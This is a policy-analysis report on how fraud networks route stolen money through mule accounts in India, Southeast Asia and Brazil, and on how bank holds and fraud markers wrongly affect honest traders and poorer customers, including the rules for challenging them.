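| Rajasthan, 2025 | 1,248 suspicious accounts | Rapid cash withdrawals | The home ministry's cybercrime centre noticed small credits followed by withdrawals |

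The Indian authorities say that forwarding money within 10 to 20 minutes made the Punjab network harder to detect. But they don't give its earlier speed, so the case does not show that forwarding became faster in response to a control. Europol also says online fraud was faster in 2025 than before, but gives no measurements. The Punjab accounts were active from January to December 2024, and the Reserve Bank of India did not announce MuleHunter.AI until that December, so the network is very unlikely to have been responding to it.

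It is well documented that fraud networks rent other people's accounts. The Punjab network recruited some of its account holders in poor neighbourhoods and addiction treatment centres. Telangana's cybercrime police arrested 81 people in five other states in 2025, and 53 of them had received commissions for letting stolen money pass through their accounts, according to The Week's *Telangana Cyber Security Bureau arrests 81 people in multi-state special operation* (2025).

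There is much weaker evidence that networks seek out accounts with a genuine history, which would be harder for a classifier to flag. BioCatch says that mule accounts often look legitimate because they belong to real customers, but most of the official cases that mention an account's age involve new accounts. That may be because new accounts are easier for investigators to notice. The Punjab bank noticed its accounts partly because they were new, and it might never have noticed an account with years of salary payments.

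Some networks may not have needed to adapt. Police in Telangana checked 1,888 suspected mule accounts linked to 9,431 cases across India, about five per account, according to ETV Bharat's *TGCSB Launches 'Operation Crackdown' To Target Mule Accounts, Finds 9,431 Cybercrime Links*. Some accounts were involved in hundreds of cases. Either the complaints arrived too late to stop further payments, or the banks left the accounts open after the first complaints.

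### Moving to another country or leaving the payment system

After authorities in Thailand, China and elsewhere raided large scam centres near the borders of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, the operators moved to other parts of the world or to smaller sites such as villas, according to an Associated Press report published by B360 Nepal. "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped," an analyst at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said. In its review of the first half of 2026, the UN's crime research institute also calls displacement the dominant pattern (UNICRI (2026)).

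Policing only partly explains the spread of these groups. In Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, a UNODC official describes it as natural growth as well as a hedge against further disruption.

These sources describe where the scammers work, while *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* covers where the money goes. It reports BioCatch's claim that the raids shifted mule accounts into India. Official sources support part of that claim. Handlers in Cambodia directed the Punjab network and one of the leaders of the Gurugram network, and both networks used Indian accounts to receive victims' money.

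The investigations do not confirm the shift over time that BioCatch describes. The Punjab accounts were receiving money from January 2024, before most of the two years in which BioCatch says the shift took place. Indian accounts are also convenient for collecting money from Indian victims, because UPI and other domestic systems can pay into them within seconds. Indian authorities could test the claim by publishing the share of reported losses that went directly to foreign accounts each month and comparing it with the dates of the raids.

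In a broader survey by Andriyanto and colleagues, banks and payment firms reported that mule accounts were moving to places with weaker supervision or enforcement, and that criminal groups often switched accounts. This gives some support to the idea that networks move accounts to avoid enforcement, but the survey does not separate the effect of a bank's model from that of police action.

Other networks leave the payment system. Some Australian banks have controls to stop customers from sending scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Scammers now persuade some victims to withdraw cash and deposit it at a cryptocurrency ATM, into an account that the scammer controls. Australian authorities say scammers do this to get round the banks' controls, which makes this one of the few cases with a stated motive. They do not specify whether those controls are fixed rules or classifiers. A model that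 scores only transfers could not flag these payments, though the bank could still notice an unusually large cash withdrawal.

Members of the Rajasthan network also withdrew victims' money in cash, sent it to Dubai through informal money dealers, and received the equivalent in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The authorities do not say whether this was a response to a control or just the network's usual way of paying its organisers abroad. Either way, the operator of a payment system can no longer follow the money once someone withdraws it.

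Pooled accounts can hide money while it is still inside the banking system. In Brazil, a firm may keep many customers' money in one account under its own name, so other institutions cannot see whose money it is. Monitor do Mercado reports that the authorities have ordered institutions to close accounts used in this way after investigations found that criminal organisations were using them to hide the origin of money. An account-level classifier would score the combined activity of many customers, most of whom might be honest.

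### Small payments to test whether accounts still work

In 2023 a Chinese bank noticed accounts making very small transfers shortly before large batches of payments. It reported the accounts to China's financial intelligence unit, the agency that analyses suspicious transactions. The unit found that a fraud network was using the small transfers to check that its accounts still worked and had not been frozen. The network used each set of accounts for only a few days before switching to another, and passed victims' money through shell companies it had set up in advance. The police later broke up nine groups laundering the money and arrested more than 20 people.

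This is the closest documented case to probing, but the network was testing for freezes, not learning how a model scores payments. A freeze can follow a victim's complaint, a police order, a fixed rule or a classifier's score, and a test transfer doesn't show which one caused it. The authorities say that the network switched accounts to evade monitoring, but they don't specify what kind of monitoring. In laboratory tests such as FRAUD-RLA, by contrast, the attacker deliberately varies its payments and records which variations succeed.

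There is little public evidence that fraud networks deliberately probe a central bank's model. None of the police, central bank, Europol or UN sources discussed here describes a case. Investigators mainly look for stolen money and the people who took it, so they might not notice a series of tests in which no victim lost anything. A central bank that did find probing would also have good reason not to disclose it.

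The Chinese tests first made the bank suspicious, so other banks could look for the same pattern. But a network that learned banks were looking for it might make its tests look like everyday payments.

### How generative AI affects detection

Generative AI can help criminals pass the checks that come before a payment. The State Bank of Vietnam cited deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as one reason for its stricter rules on company customers. A fake face that passes the biometric check lets a criminal open or use an account under someone else's name. The account's record would then show a successful identity check, which a classifier might treat as a sign of safety.

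Europol also reports that fraud groups use AI to write call scripts and computer code, and that voice chatbots screen potential victims before a person takes over. UNODC has documented deepfakes and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. These tools can help scammers reach more people and sound more convincing. They do not disguise the resulting payment, although a persuaded victim will approve it on their own phone. The authorities give no example of a network using generative AI to design payments that a fraud model would accept.

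### Which networks investigators see

All these cases involve networks that somebody noticed. Andriyanto and colleagues asked government agencies in 17 jurisdictions how investigations into scam centres began. Victims' reports or complaints prompted investigations in 82% of the jurisdictions, and reports of suspicious transactions did so in 59%. Networks whose victims never complain, or that have learned to avoid the patterns banks report, are therefore probably under-represented. India supplied case studies but was not among the 17.

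Police descriptions also tend to make a network look more orderly than it may be. In the Punjab case, police described foreign handlers at the top, Indian intermediaries below them and account holders at the bottom. That may be accurate, but police often describe networks this way after making arrests and before a court has tested the evidence. In Hyderabad, the commissioner said private banks were opening most of the mule accounts. Of the 32 bank employees arrested, 27 worked for private banks, but the police chose whom to pursue and gave no figures for mule accounts at each bank.

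Police often cannot reach the people who choose a network's methods. In the Punjab case, the handlers were in Cambodia and other parts of Southeast Asia. Police arrested four main suspects and recovered Rs 1.1 million in cash, less than 1% of the money that had passed through the accounts. Investigators found the handlers' instructions on seized phones, but these covered receiving deposits and converting them into cryptocurrency. They may not explain why the handlers wanted the money moved within 20 minutes or which bank controls they were worried about.

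## Evidence on wrongly held accounts and who bears the cost

When a fraud network changes its methods, people outside it can be harmed. In September 2025, Thai banks held money in the accounts of market traders and online sellers who had unknowingly sold goods to launderers. A debit hold stops the account holder from taking out one sum or the whole balance. A hold saves a victim's money only if the bank acts fast, so banks often impose one before anyone knows whether the account holder is guilty.

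### How stolen money reached Thai traders

Trairong Phiewphan, the head of Thailand's cyber police, said gangs used to pass stolen money through several mule accounts and then convert it into cryptocurrency. More recently, they had begun using mule accounts to buy goods to resell, first from large retailers and then from small vendors, according to The Nation's *Cyber police to revise account freezing criteria following social outcry* (2025). He gave no dates or figures and did not name any control the gangs were trying to avoid.

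A 2025 royal decree requires Thai banks to halt transactions in accounts they suspect of links to mule accounts, so that victims can recover their money (The Nation, *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure*, 2025). Stolen money moves on in three minutes, according to the Bank of Thailand governor's speech in The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025). Victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, an assistant governor said in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). Tracing therefore usually starts late, and the authorities look for the money in every account it has passed through.

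In a hypothetical example, a scammer takes 50,000 baht from a victim at noon. The money goes through two mule accounts within minutes, and someone spends 12,000 of it on a refrigerator at a small shop. The shopkeeper hands over the refrigerator and pays her supplier 9,000. When the victim complains the next morning, the mule accounts are empty, so the bank puts a hold of 12,000 on the shopkeeper's account. If she has only 4,000 left, she cannot use any of it. If the authorities follow the money one step further, the supplier faces a hold too.

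The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025) reports that the central bank found police had sometimes ordered banks to freeze more than an account contained, which made the balance appear negative. Such orders may explain why some customers said they had lost the use of their whole accounts, while officials insisted that banks were holding only the suspect sums.

### Whether a model, a rule or a list caused the holds

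Officials gave several reasons for the holds, and most of them do not involve a classifier:

| What led to the hold | Who described it | What selected the account |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing money from a reported fraud | Central bank | The path of the money |
| A police order to freeze an account | Central bank | Police |
| A large sum arriving suddenly from an unusual source | Cyber police | A bank's automatic system, which could be a fixed rule or a classifier |
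| The holder's name on a shared list | Central bank and bankers' association | An earlier finding about the person |

The central bank attributed the September holds mainly to wider tracing by the police centre for technology crime and the banks, which brought in more accounts, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025).

The shared list is part of the Central Fraud Registry. A trade report by Fintech News Singapore calls what appears to be the same system "AI-driven". A joint statement by the Bank of Thailand and Thai Bankers' Association (2024) says banks use the system to exchange data on money trails. It also holds the names of high-risk people, and banks block these people's electronic banking channels until the people can prove the facts. Banks may use models to decide whom to investigate, but the system as officially described does not require one.

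In June 2024 the central bank moved from acting against single accounts to acting against the people who held them. By that December, banks had closed 1.75 million mule accounts belonging to 134,000 people, about 13 each, according to Bangkok Post's *BOT clamps down on mule accounts*. A mistake about one person can therefore affect every account that person holds. In The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025), a doctor at a Bangkok hospital complained that he had lost access to nine accounts, including those that received his salary, after a gang used his identity number to open an electronic wallet.

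The Thai holds are therefore poor evidence of how often classifiers wrongly flag honest customers, but they show what happens after a wrong flag, whatever produced it. They could also affect classifiers if a bank recorded the shopkeeper as a mule and trained a model on that record.

### How many accounts, and how many mistakes

Reported numbers of frozen accounts in Thailand differ by a factor of hundreds. *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers’ Accounts* (Tomas, 2025) reported that banks had frozen more than three million accounts. Officials put the number at about 10,000 for 7–11 September, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). The larger number may come from a running total, because the governor said that week that the central bank had dealt with more than 2.8 million mule accounts.

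The table below compares September with other periods. The first two rows come from The Nation's *AOC suspends over 92,000 mule accounts in first two months of 2025* (2025), which covers the government's Anti-Online Scam Operation Centre (AOC). The third comes from Regulation Asia's *Bank of Thailand*, a page of regulatory news, and the last from Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026).

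| Period | Accounts | Officials' term | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023–February 2025 | 547,558 | Suspended or closed | 7,900 |
| January–February 2025 | over 92,000 | Suspended | 10,900 |
| 14 April–20 July 2025 | nearly 182,000 | Frozen | 13,000 |
| 7–11 September 2025 | about 10,000 | Suspended | 10,000 |
| October 2025–June 2026 | over 351,000 | Closed | 9,000 |

The weekly average for September does not stand out. Authorities said at the time that the number of suspensions had not risen significantly, although the central bank also said that wider tracing had led to more suspensions. The outcry may have had more to do with who lost access to their money than with the number of suspensions, as tracing moved from mules to shopkeepers. The terms in the third column differ in meaning, so the weekly averages are only roughly comparable.

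None of these counts shows how many holders were honest. The closest substitute is the number of accounts that officials released on appeal. On 14 September they reviewed just over 100 cases and released 11. The Nation reported that most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money. The central bank's assistant governor instead blamed limits on verification, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025).

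If verification was the obstacle, many of the remaining holders could have been honest. Even a direct link to a mule is weak evidence of guilt, because the shopkeeper in the example also received stolen money directly from one. The 11 releases suggest that there were at least 11 mistakes in that group, and there may have been more.

More than 1,300 people contacted the AOC for help, but only 300 gave the name, identity card number, account number and bank needed for a decision. Officials released roughly 30 accounts, which was about 10% of the 300 and about 2% of everyone who made contact. The published figures do not show how many of the others were mules, gave up, or left out a required number.

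### How traders and customers reacted

Some shops stopped accepting transfers. A chicken-rice restaurant in Nakhon Ratchasima put up a sign suspending QR payments, and an electronics shop in Uthai Thani did the same because its owner could not tell which customers were genuine. A durian and seafood seller in Khon Kaen could not easily stop, since 70–80% of her daily sales came by transfer. Vendors at one market kept their QR codes because most customers carried no cash, according to Chiang Mai Citylife's *Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks* (2025).

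Suan Dusit University polled 1,154 people in Thailand from 16 to 19 September. The Nation's *Majority of Thais fear bank accounts could be frozen* (2025) reports that about 75% worried that a bank might freeze their account without notice. A third said they were withdrawing and using cash, and 22% were spreading their money over several accounts. Customers also queued at cash machines. Spreading money over several accounts could itself look suspicious, and Thai senators urged the authorities not to identify mules solely by how many accounts they had or how often they made transfers.

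An opposition politician who suspected vote-buying said that cash withdrawals reached a monthly record of 127 billion baht in September. The central bank replied that people had withdrawn cash because they feared the mule-account crackdown, and that payments had returned to normal from October (The Nation's *BOT rebuts People’s Party, says THB160 billion cash spike not vote-buying* (2026)). The central bank had an interest in ruling out vote-buying, but the timing, the queues and the poll all fit its explanation. A few thousand wrongly held accounts can therefore change how millions of people pay, at least for a month.

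Evidence on individual cases is much weaker. Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) repeats three cases that a Thai newspaper took from a Facebook page. In one, the authorities froze an account twice over an 860-baht payment. In another, a merchant could not use about 169,000 baht for seven days and did not know whom to contact. In the third, a merchant waited almost two months for the freeze to be lifted, submitted 20 kilograms of documents and spent tens of thousands of baht on printing and meetings with officials. Nobody has published a check of these claims.

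### What the Thai authorities changed

The Bank of Thailand and the Thai Bankers' Association cut the target for releasing an honest customer's money to four hours, or one working day at most, down from three to seven days. Officials would review requests three times a day, at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Small balances of 100–500 baht and merchants who regularly received payments for goods or food would come first. Police set a 12-hour target for restoring access, according to Pattaya Mail's *Royal Thai Police order 12-hour review to unfreeze wrongly blocked bank accounts*.

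Small retailers complained of little or no warning of holds (Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts*). Banks also agreed to notify customers of a hold and state the exact amount (Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts*). A temporary hold had to end after seven days unless the police or the anti-money-laundering office issued a seizure order. The central bank promised a system to release honest holders' accounts without waiting for them to ask. In December 2025 it put into effect mandatory fraud-management guidelines that focus particularly on mule accounts (Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025)).

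These were targets, and the authorities have not published how long releases actually took. The government also gave no figure for wrongful holds when it announced the 351,000 closures in July 2026.

In August 2026 the central bank acknowledged that suspensions were still affecting people who had not intended to commit an offence, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026). A customer who applied to one bank might not regain accounts elsewhere, because responsibility depended on the level of risk and the reason for the hold. The doctor with nine accounts could need several decisions to undo one mistake. Another official warned that tougher measures due that month might affect innocent people, Thairath (2026) reported.

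### India: held accounts without a count of mistakes

Indian shops are exposed in much the same way, since UPI lets a mule pay a tea stall or a pharmacy as easily as another mule. A mule may also buy food as an ordinary customer, using the account that received stolen money. The police registry listed 3.21 million first-layer mule accounts in June 2026. If we assume that one in ten of them made a single payment to an honest seller after receiving a victim's money, tracing every payment would lead to as many as 321,000 sellers, or fewer if several mules used the same shop.

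The harm from a wrongful hold depends on whether the bank holds the disputed sum or the whole account. Suppose a mule pays a street vendor Rs 200 and the vendor has Rs 20,000 in the account. Holding the disputed sum ties up Rs 200, while holding the account ties up all Rs 20,000. The Reserve Bank of India's directions of November 2026 warn banks against imposing account-level holds mechanically, as Gupta (2026) points out in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*.

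The best Indian figure on who holds suspect accounts comes from Durg district, where 27% of the accounts police examined had no link to a criminal case. Banks may not have restricted all of these accounts, so the share is not an error rate for holds. The records also do not show the holders' incomes.

The Reserve Bank of India keeps no data on amounts frozen, so there is no national figure. In August 2026 the Supreme Court told the authorities to resolve disputes over frozen accounts quickly and asked for figures, by state and by bank, on grievances registered and settled, according to The Pioneer's *SC gives RBI four weeks to frame SOP on cyber fraud accounts* (2026). These figures would show where complaints build up, but they would leave out people who never complain, such as a vendor who loses Rs 200 and decides it isn't worth complaining.

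Customers of small banks may wait longer for a decision. Gupta argues that large banks can run a fraud desk day and night, while small urban co-operative banks must meet the same standard with fewer skilled staff. She does not measure waiting times.

### Why a detector may flag poorer customers more often

Many signs of a mule account are also signs of a low or irregular income. Mobile-money research gives a clear view of the features involved. Nahimana and Gaba compute, among other things, an index that compares the cash paid into an account with the cash taken out:

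α = (cash in − cash out) / (cash in + cash out + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A mule who passes everything on has an α near 0. So does a trader who pays in 30,000 of takings and withdraws 30,000 to buy stock. A better-off customer who pays in 30,000 and withdraws 10,000 has an α of 0.5. On this feature alone, the trader looks like the mule.

Another feature measures how unevenly transactions are spaced:

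*B* = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ),

where μ is the average gap between transactions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account with one transaction every 30 days has a *B* of −1. A casual worker whose transactions come at gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 27 days has a *B* of about 0.2, which is nearer to the bursts of activity that a mule account might show.

Other warning signs on the list could also match honest customers. Repeated deposits near the limit for accounts with light identity checks may mean that someone is splitting up a large sum, but a customer who has only that kind of account can reach the limit with ordinary income. Many small transfers into a business wallet are a sign of laundering, but they are also normal for a food stall. A dormant wallet that receives a large sum may belong to a farmer paid at harvest.

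Links between accounts could also lead to wrongful holds. The model that Ahmad and Deodhar tested on Indian accounts places those that share an address close together, so a mule's neighbours in a crowded building could receive higher risk scores. Where a model uses device data, relatives who share a phone with a mule could too.

A classifier can avoid these mistakes if its training data include enough honest traders and casual workers for it to learn other features that separate them from mules. It will do worse if the honest accounts in the data mostly belong to salaried customers. Recruitment makes the problem harder. The Punjab network found some of its account holders in poor neighbourhoods, so poverty may be associated with mule accounts in the labels, and a model that uses this association will also flag honest neighbours. These customers may be less able to build up the long, steady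 history that a detector scores as low-risk, which is the unequal ability to adapt that Hu and colleagues modelled.

A single error rate can hide all this. The invented figures below have an overall false-positive rate of 0.5%, the same as in Ahmad and Deodhar's test.

| Honest customers | Number | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or little-used accounts | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2% |
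| Established accounts | 800,000 | 1,000 | 0.125% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

Holders of new or little-used accounts are a fifth of the customers but are affected by 80% of the mistakes. It is not known whether real detectors behave like this. The headline error rates from the Indian accounts, the simulated British payments and the mobile-money study are not broken down by income, region or type of account. An operator could test this by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged customers in each group. It would need to record income or a substitute for it, such as whether the account has only basic identity checks.

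Some holds apply to every account of a certain type. In July 2025 PPATK, Indonesia's financial intelligence unit, temporarily halted transactions on dormant accounts because it had found criminals using them without their owners' knowledge (PPATK (2025)). Such a rule affects every honest owner of a dormant account, even if no classifier makes a mistake. People who use a bank only occasionally, perhaps to receive a grant or seasonal pay, are probably over-represented among these owners.

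The evidence for the steps in this argument varies widely:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Launderers pay honest sellers with stolen money | Reported by Thai police, not counted |
| Banks hold sellers' money as a result | Acknowledged by the Thai central bank, not counted |
| Detectors use features that resemble irregular work and small trade | Documented in published models |
| Poorer customers show these features more often | Inferred |
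| Detectors wrongly flag poorer customers more often | Inferred |
| A hold of the same length hurts them more | Reported by traders, not measured |

### The same hold at different incomes

A business with several accounts can often keep operating when a bank freezes one of them. A commentator told the Bangkok Post that small vendors and street-food sellers may have a single account and depend on each day's takings. The durian seller in Khon Kaen said that without her account she could not buy stock and her business would collapse.

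A hold on a bank account could nearly end a small vendor's trade within three days. Suppose a food vendor sells 2,000 baht a day, spends 70% of sales on ingredients and receives 75% of sales by transfer. If her bank holds the whole account, she has 500 baht in cash from that day's sales, which buys enough ingredients for 714 baht of sales the next day. Only 179 baht of that arrives in cash, so sales fall to 255 baht on the following day and 91 baht on the day after. This assumes that she has no other savings or credit, that customers keep paying by transfer, and that she spends nothing on food or rent for her family.

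If the bank held only 860 baht, the sum in one of the reported Thai cases, she would lose less than half a day's sales and could carry on. The amount held can therefore matter more to her than the length of the hold, since cutting a whole-account hold from seven days to three would still leave her almost without stock.

A vendor in her position might ask customers to pay into a relative's account. That would keep the stall open, but mule networks also receive money in other people's accounts, so the workaround could lead to a second hold. The Thai policy allows all of a person's accounts to be closed at once, which leaves them unable to fall back on a second bank.

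Challenging a hold also takes a larger share of a poorer person's income. A stall owner who spends a day visiting a police station loses that day's sales, and pays as much as a company does to print documents.

### What a missed mule costs

Fraud victims can be poor too. A vendor who loses her savings to a scammer can't use the money, just like one whose bank holds her account, and she is less likely to get it back. Thai fraud losses came to nearly 98 billion baht in a single year. The central bank did not break that total down by income, so it does not show whether victims are poorer on average than customers whose accounts were wrongly held, and the two groups may often be similar.

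In Brazil, a first-layer mule account received an average of 3.19 victims' payments a month in 2025, and accepted cases averaged R$1,975. As a rough estimate, leaving a missed account open for another month would expose victims to losses of about R$6,300. Closing it would save less if the network sent the victims to another account.

A hold is worthwhile on average if the money it saves for victims exceeds what it costs honest holders. Let *p* be the share of held accounts that are mules, *S* the average saving from a correct hold and *C* the average cost of a wrong one. The benefit is larger when

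*p* > *C* / (*S* + *C*).

Suppose *S* is 5,000 baht. If a week without the account costs an honest trader 5,000 baht, at least half of the holds must be correct to break even. If the bank holds only the disputed sum and releases it within hours, the cost might fall to 200 baht, and holds would break even if about 4% were correct. A detector with 15% precision, which is plausible when mules are rare, would break even if each wrong hold cost about 880 baht.

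Faster and narrower holds let a bank act on weaker suspicion without doing more harm than good, even if its model doesn't improve. The formula counts a baht lost by a street vendor the same as a baht lost by a wealthy victim. A regulator that gave more weight to poorer people's losses would have to know who the fraud victims and the held account holders were, and neither the fraud totals nor the hold totals include this information.

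Releasing money too quickly is risky because a real mule can also phone a hotline and claim to be a shopkeeper. Thai officials say most people who gave full details had accounts that behaved like mule accounts. Checking the goods sold, the delivery or the supplier's invoice could distinguish shopkeepers from mules better than payment patterns alone. But Trairong said that some vendors staged fake sales with scammers for a commission, and such vendors would have invoices too.

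Holding the money does not by itself return it to victims. Kanthaudom (2026) reports that about 4 billion baht was in held accounts and wallets in August 2026, when Thailand introduced a regulation on returning such money to victims of online crime. Until then, money taken from a victim and found in a mule account could remain out of reach of both the victim and the account holder.

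## Rules for challenging a hold or a fraud marker

When a bank freezes an honest trader's account, the trader needs to know why, whom to contact and when the hold will end. In 2026 India wrote a national procedure for challenging debit holds, and Brazil wrote one for challenging fraud markers. The rules also cover holds that don't come from a classifier, since a fixed limit or another bank's report can also start one. They matter to classifiers because they determine how much a customer learns about what the bank detected and which mistakes the bank finds out about.

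### India before the new rules

Indian banks were long unsure how far they could act alone. BioCatch, citing a draft framework from the Indian Banks' Association, describes the country's anti-money-laundering law as a significant obstacle to immediate action. However, according to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the Kerala High Court allowed banks to freeze debits without warning if they had reason to suspect the transactions and told the account holder afterwards. TaxTMI, a tax and legal information site, summarises a ruling that treats such freezes as lawful but limits them to three months unless the police or a court orders otherwise.

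A dispute in Delhi shows how little a customer might learn about why a bank has not made a transfer. *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors* (Justice Jasmeet Singh, 2026) describes a firm that received Rs 37 million on 8 July 2026 under a business agreement and asked UCO Bank to transfer money out. The bank did not do so, and staff told the firm orally that identity formalities were incomplete. The firm completed a biometric check on 10 July. On 13 July its business partner cancelled the deal because the transfer had not gone through, and demanded a refund. On 14 July the bank blamed missing papers from a transfer between two of its own branches.

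In court the bank relied on an internal circular, under which it blocks an account's digital channels and restricts transactions at the counter when the account passes a limit the bank has set for that customer. In August the court sent the firm back to its branch with its documents and told the bank to reconsider the limit. The bank then asked for tax turnover, sales invoices and a reconciliation of every transaction. The firm refused because it did not want to disclose confidential information about its clients. By 6 October it was asking the court to strike down the automatic block.

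A large credit followed at once by an outgoing transfer is also typical of mule accounts, so the bank had grounds to ask questions. But the firm had answered the first reason before it heard the second, and nearly three months later it was still arguing about the limit.

### The Supreme Court's order and the Reserve Bank's directions

India's Supreme Court took up the subject in a case it opened on its own initiative about "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as officials and tell victims they are under arrest. In February 2026 the court heard that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) already had a draft procedure for temporary holds, according to the law firm AMLEGALS's *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud*. On 4 August the court gave the RBI four weeks to issue a procedure.

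The RBI's list of consultations (2026) dates the draft directions to 11 September, with comments open until 2 October. The RBI issued the final directions on 27 November, almost three months after the court's deadline. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) reports that they cover six categories of bank, from large commercial banks to urban co-operatives, and take effect on 1 July 2027 unless a bank adopts them sooner.

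The table combines EconoTimes' account of the draft with reports of the final text in Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) and Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026).

| Step | September draft | November directions |
|---|---|---|
| What can lead to a hold | A suspected mule transaction of Rs 1,000 or more that a monitoring system flags | A transaction or account that the bank considers highly suspicious |
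| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Bank's time to decide | 10 days from the explanation, or 30 days from the hold if none arrives | 7 days from the explanation |
| End of the hold if no authority orders it to continue | 60 days at most | 31st day after the bank's report to the police, subject to its own checks |
| Hold on the whole account | Last resort, in exceptional circumstances | Not to be applied mechanically |

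A customer whose bank places a hold on 1 August 2027 would have until about 8 August to explain. The bank would have to decide by 15 August, and if it still suspected the customer, it would report the case to the police. If it reported the case that day and the police did not reply, the hold would end on 15 September, after 45 days instead of the 60 in the draft.

The new end date is less firm, though, because a bank must lift the hold on the 31st day only if it is satisfied with its "enhanced due diligence", the further checks it must make on the account after reporting to the police. Under the draft, only a direction from the police or another competent authority could extend a hold past 60 days. The final text therefore shortens the usual hold but gives banks more discretion to extend it when their checks leave doubts.

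A week is also a short time to find invoices. A bank must notify customers promptly if it has their mobile number or email address, and otherwise by the end of the next working day. A letter could take several days to reach a migrant worker who has changed numbers. As Gupta points out, the bank must report the account to the police if it receives no explanation, so a customer who misses the letter is reported just like one who gives an unsatisfactory explanation.

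Read literally, the definitions can also cover honest traders. A highly suspicious account can be one that its holder uses on their own behalf, "knowingly or unknowingly", to receive the proceeds of fraud, which includes the account of a shopkeeper who sells a refrigerator to a mule. She has some protection because the bank must also judge the account suspicious enough to need action, and Business Standard quotes a clarification that not every account with a suspicious transaction is highly suspicious. Proving that the sale was real may not take her outside the definition, but it should change the bank's judgement.

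Under the draft, as Business Standard (2026) explained in September, monitoring systems could include artificial intelligence and machine learning, and banks could restrict the suspect sum rather than the account. The draft also had a sharper boundary, a Rs 1,000 threshold that would have kept a Rs 200 sale by a street vendor out of the procedure. This threshold would have been a public rule of the kind that Hardt and colleagues study. To bring in Rs 50,000 in payments of Rs 999 or less, a network would need 51 payments. That would be inconvenient for a scammer on the telephone but easier for someone who already controls a victim's account, although 51 small credits would be a warning sign.

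Every hold needs approval at an "appropriately higher level" within the bank, so a person reviews the model's score before the bank holds a customer's money. But the Punjab network described earlier moved money on within 10 to 20 minutes. A bank without a senior officer on duty at night would either approve holds too late or delegate the decision to staff so junior that approval became a formality. One alternative would be an automatic hold that lapses after a few hours unless a senior officer confirms it. Brazil's precautionary freeze is similar but can last up to 72 hours.

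### Complaints, refunds and liability in India

The central bank's directions govern holds that a bank places based on its own assessment. Each bank must name officers to handle complaints, publish their contact details and resolve complaints within 30 days. If a bank takes the full 30 days, the hold may have nearly expired by then.

The home ministry offers a separate route. Its procedure for the national cybercrime portal includes a Grievance Redressal Module for account holders and a Money Restoration Module for victims. The portal collects victims' complaints, so the grievance module seems meant mainly for people whose accounts banks or police restricted after such a complaint. According to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams* (2026), the Supreme Court said that people should ordinarily try the grievance module first, but that using it does not stop them from going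 to court. The court also told states to start running both modules quickly and publicize them, which suggests that many states had not yet done so.

In August, the court asked for figures on grievances and on the sums returned to victims. The authorities do not appear to have published the grievance figures. The Pioneer reported that, at the time of the request, only 18 states had set up the cybercrime coordination centres that the court wanted everywhere.

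Roy reports in *Digital arrest scams* that on 30 November 2026 the Supreme Court ordered banks to release held money within 48 hours of receiving a refund order from a competent authority. A bank may delay for specific reasons, which it must give in writing to the authority that made the order. A refund order could therefore arrive while the shopkeeper still has five days left to explain her sale. She could then lose the money before anyone reads her invoice, unless the authority has already heard from her or the bank delays the release.

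The court also asked the central bank to consider stricter liability for banks that fail to detect suspicious transactions. In the simulation by Mayo and colleagues, banks with more liability for fraud used more defences. A bank that must compensate victims for missed fraud, but pays nothing to customers whose accounts it wrongly holds, has a reason to hold more accounts and release them slowly. A fixed payment for each wrongful hold would counteract this incentive. It would also give mules a reason to file false claims, so a bank would need to confirm the mistake before paying.

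### Brazil: a marker that lasts five years

In Brazil a customer can face a fraud marker, which lasts longer than a hold. The marker attaches to a tax number, the CPF for a person or the CNPJ for a company, rather than to one account. Resolution 506 of September 2025 lets a payment provider mark its own customer's number in connection with a specific fraudulent transaction. It also created the duty, described earlier, to refuse that customer's Pix payments.

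Under Resolution 587 of 18 September 2026, the marker now records a "founded suspicion" of fraud, and the provider that places it is responsible for it, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. A marked customer can contest the marker and must get a decision within seven days. The resolution also wrote into the rules the five-year duration that the central bank's directory already applied.

The change in wording matters to anyone who trains a model on markers. A founded suspicion is one provider's opinion, perhaps based on a classifier's score, whereas a training label is supposed to record what happened. A second provider that uses the marker as a label trains its model to reproduce the first provider's suspicions.

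Even a small error rate could affect many people over five years. Providers accepted 330,000 complaints a month in 2025, which suggests roughly 100,000 accounts a month at about 3.2 victims' payments per account. If one account in a hundred belonged to an honest person, and each of those people received a marker, about 1,000 honest people would join the list each month. After five years it would contain some 60,000 of them, minus those who had contested successfully. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an assumption. Brazil has not yet published figures on contests, and the procedure was less than three months old at the start of December 2026.

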